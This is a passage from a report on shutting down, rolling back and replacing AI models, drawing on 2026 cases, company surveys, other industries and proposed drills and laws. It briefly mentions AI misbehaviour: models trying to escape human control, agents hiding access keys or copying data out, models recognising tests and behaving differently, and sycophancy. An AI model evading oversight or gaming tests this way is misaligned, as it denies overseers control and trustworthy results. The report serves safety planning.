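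Buying the model through a reseller gave customers no protection, because resellers depended on the same model and could do little except pass on the news. GitHub suspended Fable 5 in every version of its Copilot programming assistant and apologised. Its business customers could use the model only if an administrator had switched it on, which probably limited how many relied on it. Vercel, which runs a service that forwards requests to models from many developers, told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when access would return.

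A developer could ease a shutdown by redirecting requests to another model, as Anthropic already does when it sends Fable 5's blocked requests to an Opus model. Anthropic's own apps switch automatically and label the answer with the name of the model that gave it, according to a company help page. But for customers who call its newer Opus 5 models from their own programs, Anthropic leaves automatic switching off unless they ask for it. That default is reasonable, since a silent change of model can break software that has been tested on only one, but it leaves customers who make no preparations without a fallback.

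More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, signed the letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said that companies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses and test their defences, and that the halt left them less time to prepare for attackers with similar tools. She also warned that blunt restrictions push people towards workarounds that are harder to see. Nobody put a figure on the loss, which would be hard to do because a weakness that a defender missed during those weeks may not matter until an attacker finds it.

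In India, the shutdown raised worries about relying on foreign suppliers. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that large Indian IT firms run AI projects for clients around the world on models from a handful of US companies. Ashish Tandon, chief executive of the Indian company Indusface, complained in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* that a product people had paid for and ran in production had gone within 90 minutes. Users in fact kept access for hours after the government's 90-minute deadline, but they did not know they were about to lose it. Hindustan Times' *In a first, Anthropic pulls two key AI models* reports that the European Commission saw the shutdown as another reason for Europe to rely less on foreign technology.

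When Fable 5 returned, subscription plans included it for fewer days than Anthropic had first offered, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back*. After 7 July, subscribers had to pay for it based on usage.

### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

A change in a model's behaviour can matter to users even when the service never stops. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5. ChatGPT kept working, so the users who protested were objecting to the loss of GPT-4o itself. After restoring it, OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying customers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

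*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 13% described work that depended on the model, 27% described an attachment to it as a companion, and some described both. One person who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called losing it without notice a huge blow. Lai argues that taking away people's choice of model turned private grievances into a collective protest about users' rights. But the posts show only that the two kinds of complaint tended to appear together, which doesn't establish that one led to the other.

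The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag up to March 2026 and found similar reasons for wanting the model back. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes comments from Japanese users, one of whom described crying all morning, so the attachment was not limited to English speakers. Because people who join a protest are not typical users, these studies are good evidence of the kinds of loss people felt but not of how many people felt them.

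OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before finally removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. In a service with 100 million daily users, that would be 100,000 people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some GPT-4o users tried to build their own versions before the deadline.

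OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that software developers could still use GPT-4o after its retirement from ChatGPT. But Wu found that on 17 February, four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the version matching the later ChatGPT model from its developer service. The newest remaining fixed version dates from November 2024. Someone who rebuilt a favourite assistant on "GPT-4o" could therefore get noticeably different behaviour. A business can make the same mistake if its records give a model's name without the exact version.

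The protest also shows how attachment could interfere with a safety shutdown. Some users wanted back a quality close to the emotional reliance that OpenAI was trying to reduce in newer models. A developer that withdrew a well-loved model because it was harming people should expect the same pressure, some of it from the people at risk.

### The payment agent

The wholesaler's payment problem remains even if it has a fallback model or the original model returns quickly. Stopping an agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent to another system, as an opinion article in Gulf News points out. Suppose the agent was working through 40 invoices when the developer shut the model down at 10:00. For each invoice, it sends an instruction to the bank, waits for confirmation and marks the invoice as paid.

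| State at 10:00 | Invoices | What staff need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bank has confirmed, invoice marked as paid | 24 | Check the amount and the supplier, and ask for the money back if either is wrong |
| Bank has confirmed, invoice not yet marked | 1 | Check it, then mark it as paid |
| Instruction sent, no reply from the bank | 1 | Ask the bank, and cancel the payment if it is wrong and still pending |
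| Bank is holding the payment until tonight | 4 | Approve or cancel each one before then |
| Nothing sent | 10 | Pay by hand, or wait |

If someone restarts the agent without these checks, it will find 16 invoices not marked as paid and send 16 payments. At least five would pay a supplier twice, and the one without a reply from the bank might be a sixth. Programmers can reduce this risk by giving every payment a unique reference, so that the bank rejects a second instruction with the same reference. This works only if the restarted agent or fallback model reuses the original references.

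To fill in such a table, staff need a record of what the agent did, and the agent should not be able to alter that record. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice, as Turner describes it in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, is that organisations should log the agent's actions and network traffic, and store the logs in a form that nobody can change. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from any employee's, which would let the wholesaler list every payment the agent made. It should also have only the permissions it needs, granted through passwords and keys that expire soon.

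The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent, and that this may mean cutting its network access and its link to the model as well as ending its program. If the wholesaler cuts the network, though, its agent can't receive the bank's replies, and more payments end up in doubt. If the agent is merely faulty, staff could block new payments, wait a few seconds for outstanding replies and then cut the connection. If someone has hijacked the agent, staff should cut the connection at once, even though they will have more payments to check.

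Staff should then confirm that the stop worked. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends checking that the agent can no longer reach any system and has stopped acting. Those checks would still miss the four payments waiting at the bank, which can go through without the agent.

Reversing an agent's actions gets harder with time. The wholesaler can cancel a pending payment, but once the money has arrived, the wholesaler has to rely on the supplier to return it. A sent email can't be unsent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with US, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, recommends putting resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency (quoted in AutoKaam). The wholesaler could do this by having the bank hold every payment from the agent for two hours. Staff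 would then have time to cancel a bad batch, and few suppliers would notice the delay.

Many organisations seem unready even to shut an AI agent down. The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals, and 79% had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in a high figure.

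### Eight months to leave Claude

The US Department of Defense had far more time to replace Claude than Fable 5's customers did. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed six months for another provider to take over, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

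Within days, the department allowed exceptions. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) describes a 6 March memo that allowed units to keep using Claude for critical national security work if they had no viable alternative and submitted a plan for managing the risk.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Air Force Times reports that some military users put off switching, and that others prepared to go back to Claude because they expected the Pentagon and Anthropic to settle. One contractor complained that a substitute, xAI's Grok, often gave inconsistent answers.

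The six months ran out at the end of August. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was about to finish moving its classified work off Anthropic. Two weeks later, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the department's decision to exclude the company. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reported that the department then confirmed it had stopped using Anthropic's products, eight months after the original order.

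Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* reports that the military was still using Claude to analyse intelligence and in operations against Iran until about a week before that confirmation, according to people who spoke to the BBC. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the department's main platform for organising intelligence. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, took the delay as a sign that such models are hard to remove once they are built in.

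That probably explains part of the delay, but reluctant users, exemptions and a pending court case could also explain much of it. The department was also not trying to stop a malfunctioning model, so missing the deadline by some weeks did no obvious harm. It might have moved much faster if Claude had been giving false intelligence. The episode does show that six months' notice and an order from the top are not enough if users believe the old model may come back.

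### Preparing a second model

A customer first needs to know where it uses a model. This can be difficult because some tools adopt a developer's latest model automatically. A company could have come to depend on Fable 5 within three days of its release without choosing it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises clients to search every system that might call the model for model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings. It also advises them to check a substitute against their contracts and data rules before switching, and to record which model replaced which.

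The wholesaler can test a substitute on work it has already done. Suppose it runs 500 old invoices through both models, and its usual model misreads 10 while the second misreads 30. At 2,000 invoices a day, switching would raise daily errors from 40 to 120. Knowing this, the wholesaler could plan to have a person check every large invoice whenever the second model is in use. Without the test, it might assume that all was well because the software was running.

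Prompts need testing on both models too. A single plain prompt that works on either is easier to maintain, but it may perform worse on each model than a prompt tuned for that model. The wholesaler could keep two tuned prompts instead, but would then have to test every change twice. It could also send 5% of its invoices to the second model all year round, so that it finds problems such as an expired key or a low usage limit before the first model stops.

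For some work, the last resort is to have people do it. If a wholesaler receives 1,200 customer emails a day and one employee can answer 60, it needs 20 employees to replace the model. Five employees can answer only 300, so the wholesaler should decide beforehand which quarter of the emails matters most. Those five also need enough regular practice to remember how to do the work.

### Why two providers may fail together

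A second provider seems to make a long outage almost impossible. Suppose each of two providers is available 99.5% of the time, so each is down for about 44 hours a year. If they fail independently, the share of the year in which both are down is

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

or about 13 minutes.

Two AI developers may rent servers from the same cloud company, however. Suppose that company is down 0.1% of the time and takes both developers with it, and that each developer's own faults account for the other 0.4%. Both are then down for

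0.001 + 0.004 × 0.004 ≈ 0.00102

of the year, or about 9 hours. That is 40 times as long, although each provider is exactly as reliable as before.

A government order could do even more damage. If one order every ten years stopped both providers for 19 days, the length of time Fable 5 was unavailable, it would add an average of 46 hours of downtime a year.

| Arrangement | Average time without a model, per year |
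|---|---|
| One provider | 44 hours |
| Two providers that fail independently | 13 minutes |
| Two providers on the same cloud | 9 hours |
| Two independent providers, and a 19-day order against both every ten years | 46 hours |

No order has yet stopped several developers at once. In June, customers could switch to OpenAI or to an older Claude model. But an order covering every model above some level of ability could reach all the leading US developers on the same evening.

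When one provider stops, customers who switch to another can overload it and cause a second outage. If two providers of equal size each run at 70% of capacity and one stops, the other would need 140% of its capacity to serve everybody. A customer may need to reserve backup capacity in advance and pay for it even in months without an emergency.

The most independent fallback is an open-weight model on the customer's own machines. No outside company can switch it off, though it may be weaker and the customer has to own or rent suitable chips.

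Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller companies are likely to depend on the same few frontier models and so face more risk from a shutdown. Financial regulators already treat such concentration as a danger. DORA, the EU's resilience law, requires financial firms to assess how heavily they rely on single technology suppliers and to have a plan for leaving those that support critical functions.

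### Is a shutdown too costly to use?

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio argues in an ITPro article that AI is now so embedded in business that a kill switch could create a systemic risk, especially if someone used it too readily. On this view, a developer would hesitate to stop a widely used model even when it should. The usual reply is that developers can restrict the dangerous function and give customers time to switch to another system, so they rarely have to choose between full service and none.

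An example with invented figures shows when a day's notice is better than an abrupt stop. Suppose an abrupt stop would cost 10,000 businesses $5,000 each, or $50 million in total, and a day's notice would reduce this to $500 each, or $5 million. If the fault would do $100 million of harm during that day, the total with notice would be $105 million, so an abrupt stop would be better. If the developer could reduce that harm to $10 million by disabling the faulty function, at a further cost to customers of $10 million, the total would be $25 million, so giving notice would be better.

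| Response | Harm from the fault | Cost to customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | None | $50 million | $50 million |
| Give a day's notice, change nothing else | $100 million | $5 million | $105 million |
| Disable the function, then stop after a day | $10 million | $15 million | $25 million |

Giving notice alone is the worst choice here because the fault keeps doing harm while customers prepare. Giving notice with a restriction is best, but only if the restriction works. If it failed and the full $100 million of harm followed, the total would be $115 million. In June, the officials did not trust Fable 5's safeguards to contain the problem, which left them with the costlier option.

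The 2026 cases support part of Barlet's argument. Dependence on Claude helped delay the defence phase-out, and users' attachment to GPT-4o had earlier led OpenAI to reverse the model's first withdrawal, though neither case involved an urgent danger. But Anthropic did withdraw Fable 5, and the disruption was bearable largely because an older model was already running. Developers can prepare such a fallback by telling customers in advance which model would take over in an emergency and letting them test it.

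## What recovery targets and drills do AI companies have, and what should they be?

Naming a fallback model in advance helps only if the developer can switch to it under pressure, and outsiders have little evidence that any developer has practised this. That evidence comes from companies' own survey answers, grades based on what companies publish, and the incidents of 2025 and 2026. No company gave a recovery time target in the surveys. OpenAI has published time limits for stopping a model, with 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm and 35 seconds to carry out the stop, but these do not cover restoring service.

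### A survey about rollbacks and drills

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, regularly grades AI companies on safety. For its July 2025 grades it sent them a questionnaire that included one question about emergencies. Companies could tick any of five measures:

- the ability to "rapidly roll back a deployed model to a previous version globally (within 12h)", with a successful test in the past 12 months that included internal deployments
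- the ability to restrict a model's capabilities worldwide, for instance by switching off web browsing, with a similar test
- "at least one full live emergency response drill/simulation in the past 12 months"
- a written emergency plan with a threshold for using it, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
- a 24-hour arrangement for contacting government agencies about particular risks, such as biological ones

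They could also tick "none of the above" or answer in their own words. The institute repeated the question in its next two rounds.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Own words, citing the GPT-4o rollback | Same | Same |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Four measures, but no live drill | All five | All five |
| xAI | Rollback and restriction | No answer to this question | No survey returned |
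| Anthropic | No survey returned | Referred to its published policies | Same |
| Google DeepMind | No survey returned | No answer to this question | No answer to this question |
| Meta | No survey returned | No survey returned | No answer to this question |

Only three of the seven companies in the first round of the survey replied, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). Five companies replied for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) that December, and five of nine replied for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The four that did not reply in 2026 were Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

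Z.ai is therefore the only company that has reported a live drill, but there is reason to be cautious about its answers. In July 2025 it told the institute that it had published a safety framework and was putting it into practice. A year later it answered that it had not published one. It may have read the question differently the second time, but the inconsistency shows that a ticked box is weak evidence when the company gives no date, duration or result. Z.ai also publishes the weights of many of its models, and a rollback cannot change downloaded copies.

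OpenAI cited a real emergency, the GPT-4o rollback, which is better evidence than a drill because it tests more. But the rollback took around 24 hours, twice the survey's limit, and OpenAI carried it out on a public product, so it isn't evidence about internal copies. It was also out of date. OpenAI's answers mention something it published in early May 2026, so they were completed more than 12 months after the rollback. OpenAI may have written its own answer because it could not honestly tick the box.

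The question combines having a capability with having tested it, so a company that could roll back but had never tried would have no answer that fits. It also leaves unclear whether the 12 hours start with the fault, the alarm or the order. And a company could count a tabletop discussion as a "drill/simulation", though a discussion would not test whether the switch works.

### Not disclosed, or not done

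In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practice in frontier AI, graded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI on how they would contain a model that tried to escape human control. Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026) reports that Guidelight graded them against six practices from its own standard, using only public material. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta scored lowest.

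Guidelight defines a containment plan as one that a company writes in advance and activates when it detects that a model is trying to get around human control, according to Inc. Russia. The plan specifies which permissions staff revoke, who may keep working with the model and on what terms, and when staff must shut it down completely. Guidelight's chief scientist, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, was struck by how little companies disclose about such plans.

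OpenAI earned its score mostly because it had repeatedly suspended work, including internal training, after security incidents and had described what had to happen before work resumed. It stopped some internal activities with a new model that same month, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). But Guidelight found no formal public plan for the next incident. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company has a process for restricting permissions, suspending work or taking a model offline, and has used it. Google replied that the grades did not reflect all its safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one.

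These grades are weak evidence of what a company can do, and a low one means that the company has published little. Anthropic came joint last, although it had withdrawn Fable 5 from every customer two months earlier. OpenAI came top in August, but on 20 September its automatic stop failed and a run continued for over two hours.

Companies have reasons not to publish detailed recovery plans. Lily Li, a lawyer and founder of the firm Metaverse Law, told reporters that a company that publishes very specific commitments and breaks them could face claims of misleading advertising. Detailed plans might also help an attacker. But neither reason would stop a company from confirming that it has a plan or giving the date of its last drill. After a year of questions, silence on those points should make outsiders somewhat less confident that companies have done this work, though it does not show that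 none have.

### What the safety frameworks promise

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, including all five that Guidelight graded. In these policies, companies name dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons, and describe what they will do if a model turns out to have them.

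Some of the early promises were strong. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), an online comparison, quotes Anthropic's May 2025 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI committed in April 2025 to pausing development or deployment if its safeguards could not deal with the risks it had found, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Existential Safety Strategy* (2025).

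By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had also spoken in favour of a joint pause by many companies, but had not said what would trigger or end it, or who would judge whether those conditions had been met.

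The policies were loosely worded even before that. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that readers could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto. At Google DeepMind, one or more of three corporate councils would review and approve the response once a model reached an alert threshold, but the institute could not tell which body could halt deployment without the executives' agreement. It also urged OpenAI to stop letting its leaders overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group.

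A council can sensibly decide whether to release a model next month, but it is badly suited to handling an alarm at three in the morning. The policies also cover only some of the faults that might require a stop. For example, GPT-4o's flattery and Claude's Thai characters would not have crossed the policies' thresholds, because they had nothing to do with dangerous abilities.

Drills get less attention than pauses. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised exercises to check that staff were ready for incidents, but it has since replaced that version. None of the institute's key 2026 recommendations to the nine companies concerns drills.

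### Which lessons carry over from other industries

A former OpenAI safety employee has urged Silicon Valley to rely on safety experts from nuclear engineering and aviation, according to *Frontier AI employees alarmed* in Tom's Hardware. The table shows how closely AI companies already resemble those industries and finance.

| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Finance | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Instrument reading past a set limit | Cockpit warning, or a dangerous fault found in a fleet | Order or price past a set limit | Monitoring alert, users' complaints or a government order |
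| Who decides | Automatic logic, with operators as a second route | Pilots in flight, regulators for a fleet | Software for set limits, staff for the kill switch | Mostly company staff, with some automatic stops in research |
| Stopping time | Seconds | Seconds for one system, days for a fleet | Instant for a blocked order, 45 minutes at Knight | Up to 35 seconds after an order in OpenAI's research, over an hour for Fable 5 |
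| Safe state | Reaction stopped and core cooled | Aircraft landed, or flying safely without the faulty part | Orders cancelled, positions closed or offset | Output stopped, unfinished tasks settled, agents' keys cancelled |
| Substitute | Other power stations | Other aircraft, or earlier software | Second site | Older model, or another company's |
| Rehearsal | Site exercise every two years | Simulator check every six to twelve months | Yearly backup test with member firms | No common schedule |
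| Condition for restart | Cause explained and equipment tested | Approved repair, sometimes with new training | Auction for shares, checked records for settlement | Company's own judgement, or the government's for Fable 5 |

The most useful lesson is to decide before an emergency what would justify stopping. Pilots abort a takeoff for almost any warning at low speed but for very few near V1, because stopping gets more dangerous as the aircraft speeds up. Stopping a model also does more harm as more people come to depend on it. A developer could therefore set rules in advance for each stage of a release, so that staff would need to know only which stage they were in. In the first days, when the old version is still loaded and few customers have built on the new one, the developer could roll back for almost any unexplained fault. Months later, it could reserve a full stop for serious danger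 and use restrictions for other problems.

Airlines' minimum equipment lists would also work well for AI. A developer could list the safeguards that must be working before a model may run, and how long it may run without each of the others. OpenAI's hacking tests in July ran without the monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions. If such a list had required those monitors, the tests would not have been allowed to start.

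The nuclear industry's lesson about restarts applies directly to AI systems. Requiring an explanation of the first failure before restarting takes time, but restarting without one led to a second, avoidable emergency both at the Salem nuclear plant and in OpenAI's hacking tests.

Voting among sensors works less well for AI monitoring, because four monitoring models built from the same base may all miss the same thing, while four pressure sensors with separate wiring mostly fail independently. A developer gets more from different kinds of monitors, such as one that reads the model's reasoning and another that only counts network connections.

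Clean-up is also less predictable for AI than for a nuclear reactor. An engineer can calculate roughly how much heat a reactor core will produce a week after an emergency shutdown, but nobody can calculate how many access keys an agent has hidden, so responders cannot know in advance how long they must keep searching.

### The objection that nobody knows how AI will fail

A sceptic could reject the whole comparison because AI developers have no list of known failures to plan for. Engineers know how a breaker jams or a pipe bursts, so they can set limits and rehearse accidents accordingly. A new AI model may fail in a way that no earlier model did, so the sceptic would expect developers to set thresholds in the wrong places and prepare staff for the wrong emergency.

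This is partly right, but an emergency stop responds to symptoms and doesn't need a diagnosis. The pressure limit at a reactor works whatever caused the pressure to rise. A $2 million limit connected to Knight's router would have stopped it even though nobody there remembered Power Peg. Similarly, a test job contacting an outside address or an agent creating administrator accounts is a sign of trouble, whatever the cause. Developers can set limits on actions like these without a theory of how models go wrong.

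The older industries also understood their failures less well than the objection assumes. Before Fukushima, Japan's regulators had ruled out a long loss of power, and Boeing had not foreseen how pilots would experience MCAS.

The objection does rule out precise claims about reliability. The NRC could draw on decades of demands on similar equipment to estimate how often trips fail. AI developers replace their models within months, so one model's record is weaker evidence about the next. Unlike a breaker, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Limits on actions will not catch faults like sycophancy, in which each reply looks acceptable by itself. For these faults, developers will have to accept slower detection and rely more on rollback.

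### When to stop on an uncertain alert

Most alerts leave staff unsure whether anything is wrong. They can stop the system at once and check afterwards, or let it run while they check. A simple rule compares the expected cost of each choice. Let

- p be the chance that the alert is real
- h be the harm per hour if it is real
- t be the hours needed to verify it
- c be the cost of stopping for a false alarm

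If staff wait and the alert is real, the system does harm for t hours. The expected cost of waiting is therefore p × h × t. If they stop and the alert is false, they have wasted c, so the expected cost of stopping is (1 − p) × c. If the alert is real, staff will stop the system sooner or later whichever they choose, so the cost of a justified stop appears on both sides and cancels. They should stop at once if

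p × h × t > (1 − p) × c

Suppose monitoring flags an agent in a research cluster for possibly copying customers' data to an outside server, and the only quick way to stop the agent is to halt the cluster. One in ten such alerts has proved real. If this one is real, the copying does $500,000 of harm an hour. Checking the alert takes three hours, and halting the cluster needlessly would waste $100,000 of work.

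- Waiting: 0.1 × $500,000 × 3 = $150,000
- Stopping: 0.9 × $100,000 = $90,000

Staff should stop the cluster, even though the alert is probably false. If they could check the alert within an hour, they should do that first, because waiting would cost only $50,000. Waiting 1 hour 48 minutes would cost as much as stopping the cluster.

That figure should be a deadline fixed at the start. Otherwise, staff who keep believing they need just one more hour will reapply the rule each time, conclude that waiting is better, and let the agent run all night. OpenAI's 30-minute rule avoids this problem because the clock starts only once.

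Rearranging the rule gives the chance above which staff should stop at once:

p > c ÷ (c + h × t)

The table keeps the three hours and changes the other figures.

| What staff would stop | Cost of a false stop | Harm per hour, if real | Stop at once above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One research job | $5,000 | $500,000 | 0.3% |
| A research cluster | $100,000 | $500,000 | 6% |
| A public model | $50 million | $500,000 | 97% |
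| A public model | $50 million | $1 billion | 1.6% |

Staff should therefore stop a single research job on almost any credible alert. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised against a stop on 27 June, a pause would only have delayed a test. Before stopping a widely used public model, staff should usually verify the alert, unless the possible harm is enormous. The table also shows that a company can justify acting on much weaker evidence if it can stop one job without halting the cluster.

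The rule assumes that harm builds up evenly, but a thief could copy a large model's weights in about 11 minutes, after which stopping achieves little. For dangers like that, staff should replace h × t with their estimate of the total harm that could happen during the check. The rule also assumes that a stop works at once and does no damage, which is untrue of an agent halfway through a batch of payments. Finally, it leaves out the option of restricting the system, which is often better than stopping it or leaving it running. If staff can cut the agent's network connection for $2,000 while they check, they should probably do that.

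The calculation also ignores who bears the losses. The developer bears much of the cost of a false stop, but outsiders may bear most of the harm from waiting, as Hugging Face did. A developer that counted only a tenth of the outside harm would put the harm from waiting in the cluster example at $15,000 and let the agent run. Someone other than the team that owns the job should therefore set h before any alert.

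Staff will also be unsure of p, but they can start by estimating it from past alerts. If two of the last twelve were real, p is about 17%, though twelve is a small sample and a new kind of alert has no record. The rule is best for setting thresholds in advance, when people have time to argue about the figures. During an emergency, staff should just follow the threshold.

### Proposed recovery targets

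The following limits are a proposal drawn from the evidence on AI and the three older industries. They are not an existing standard.

| Task | Proposed limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a research job | 1 minute after the order | OpenAI's Control Room takes at most 35 seconds |
| Close every public route to a model | 30 minutes after the order | Fable 5 took about 69 minutes on one route |
| Have a fallback model serving essential customers | 1 hour after the stop | Loading stored weights takes seconds or minutes |
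| Return all traffic to an earlier release | 4 hours after the decision | About 150 minutes in the worked example, about 24 hours for GPT-4o |
| Bring the faulty model back | No deadline | Depends on the repair and its tests |

Four hours is stricter than the survey's 12. If a service receives a million requests an hour and engineers shift them to the old release at a steady rate, the faulty version will answer 6 million requests during a 12-hour rollback and 2 million during a four-hour one. Twelve hours would be tolerable for a model that has become slightly worse at arithmetic, but not for one that encourages users to harm themselves. If the fault is that dangerous, the developer should close access first and use the four hours to reopen with the old release.

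The fallback limit is the most ambitious because it covers customers, such as ambulance services, whose software may not work with another model. A developer could meet it only by agreeing on the fallback with those customers beforehand.

The last row matters most. A deadline would pressure staff to restart the model before fixing the fault. Finance's two-hour recovery target can create the same pressure when records are corrupted. If the developer has promised to restore acceptable service, and a fallback can provide it, staff can keep that promise without rushing the faulty model back.

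### A drill programme with measurable results

A developer could test these limits with four drills, also offered here as a proposal.

| Drill | How often | What to measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced stop order | Monthly, at random hours | Detection, decision and execution time, and copies found | Decision within 30 minutes, execution within 1, every planted copy found |
| Rollback of live traffic | Part of the traffic quarterly, all of it yearly | Time, failed requests, and whether the old release has the fault | All traffic moved within 4 hours |
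| Loss of the control system | Quarterly | Requests served after permissions expire, and time to stop by a second route | No requests, and a stop within 15 minutes |
| Restart approval | Twice a year | Whether reviewers find a planted fault | Reviewers refuse to restart |

For the unannounced stop order, a small team starts a harmless research job that imitates a dangerous one, for example by trying to reach an outside address that the team controls. Only that team knows it is a drill. The team also leaves a few extra copies of the test model running in obscure places, because OpenAI's staff missed a low-traffic copy until 29 July. Some drills should fall at night or on a holiday to test how staff respond without time to prepare, which nuclear exercises scheduled long in advance cannot test.

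For the rollback, engineers move real users to the previous release with its own prompt, classifiers and tool formats. They start with 5% of users and stop if errors rise. A rehearsal on idle machines would not reveal the kind of incompatible requests that made Knight's rollback harmful. Afterwards, engineers must also check that they have undone everything the drill changed, which Knight failed to do after its 2011 recovery exercise.

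To rehearse losing the control system, staff switch it off for one small cluster. The engines should reject all requests as soon as their stored permissions expire. Staff then switch the control system back on, pretend it cannot stop a particular job, and end that job another way, such as by cutting the power. They should also check that the screens clearly show when a stop has failed.

In the restart drill, reviewers receive a file on an invented incident and must decide whether the model may return to service. Some files look complete but have one unexplained cause or one safeguard that has not passed its test. A manager presses the reviewers to approve the restart because customers are waiting. Other files should be sound, so that reviewers cannot pass the drill by always refusing.

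The number of drills limits what a company can learn from them. If it ran a stop drill every month for a year and all 12 succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Automatically stopping a throwaway job every day would lower that bound to about 0.8% after a year without failures, and would cost very little. But these automatic stops would test the machinery imperfectly, since Salem's breakers opened properly two days before they jammed, and they wouldn't test people, so the monthly drills would still be necessary.

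If drills are frequent, staff may start to assume that every alarm is a drill and respond slowly to a real one. Organisers can reduce this risk by revealing that an alarm was a drill only after staff have carried out the stop, so that those who guess correctly still have to do the work.

Companies could publish drill results with less legal risk than Li sees in specific promises. Reporting that the median stopping time in last year's drills was 14 minutes, for example, does not guarantee the same speed in the future. A company can leave out the methods and the names of systems, which an attacker might use. The published figures should include failures, because outsiders would otherwise learn about as little as they have from the survey's ticked boxes.

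## Who may order a shutdown, and what must developers be able to do?

AI companies choose whether to hold drills, and US federal law does not require them to have a working shutdown control. Lawmakers have proposed requiring developers to be able to stop their models, and giving officials the power to order a shutdown.

A law can give officials the power to order a shutdown, require developers to be able to carry one out, or do both. In June 2026 the US government improvised a shutdown power from export controls, although no law had required Anthropic to prepare for such an order. Without that requirement, officials may give an order that the company cannot carry out quickly. A Senate bill would require a kill switch but leave the company to decide when to use it, so an unwilling company could leave a dangerous model running.

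| Law or proposal | Must developers be able to stop a model? | Who may order a stop? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | No | Commerce Department, by requiring a licence | In force, used in June |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | Yes | Nobody outside the company | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Yes | Secretary of Homeland Security | Not enacted |
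| California's recommendations | Yes, with independent checks | State officials | Awaiting a bill |
| EU AI Act | Only in the sense that they must obey an order | European Commission | In force, usable since 2 August |

### California, from a veto to a proposed shutdown power

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. UA.News' *California Governor Newsom orders study of AI kill switches* reports that he thought its rules could hold the technology back. In 2025, he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to report certain safety incidents.

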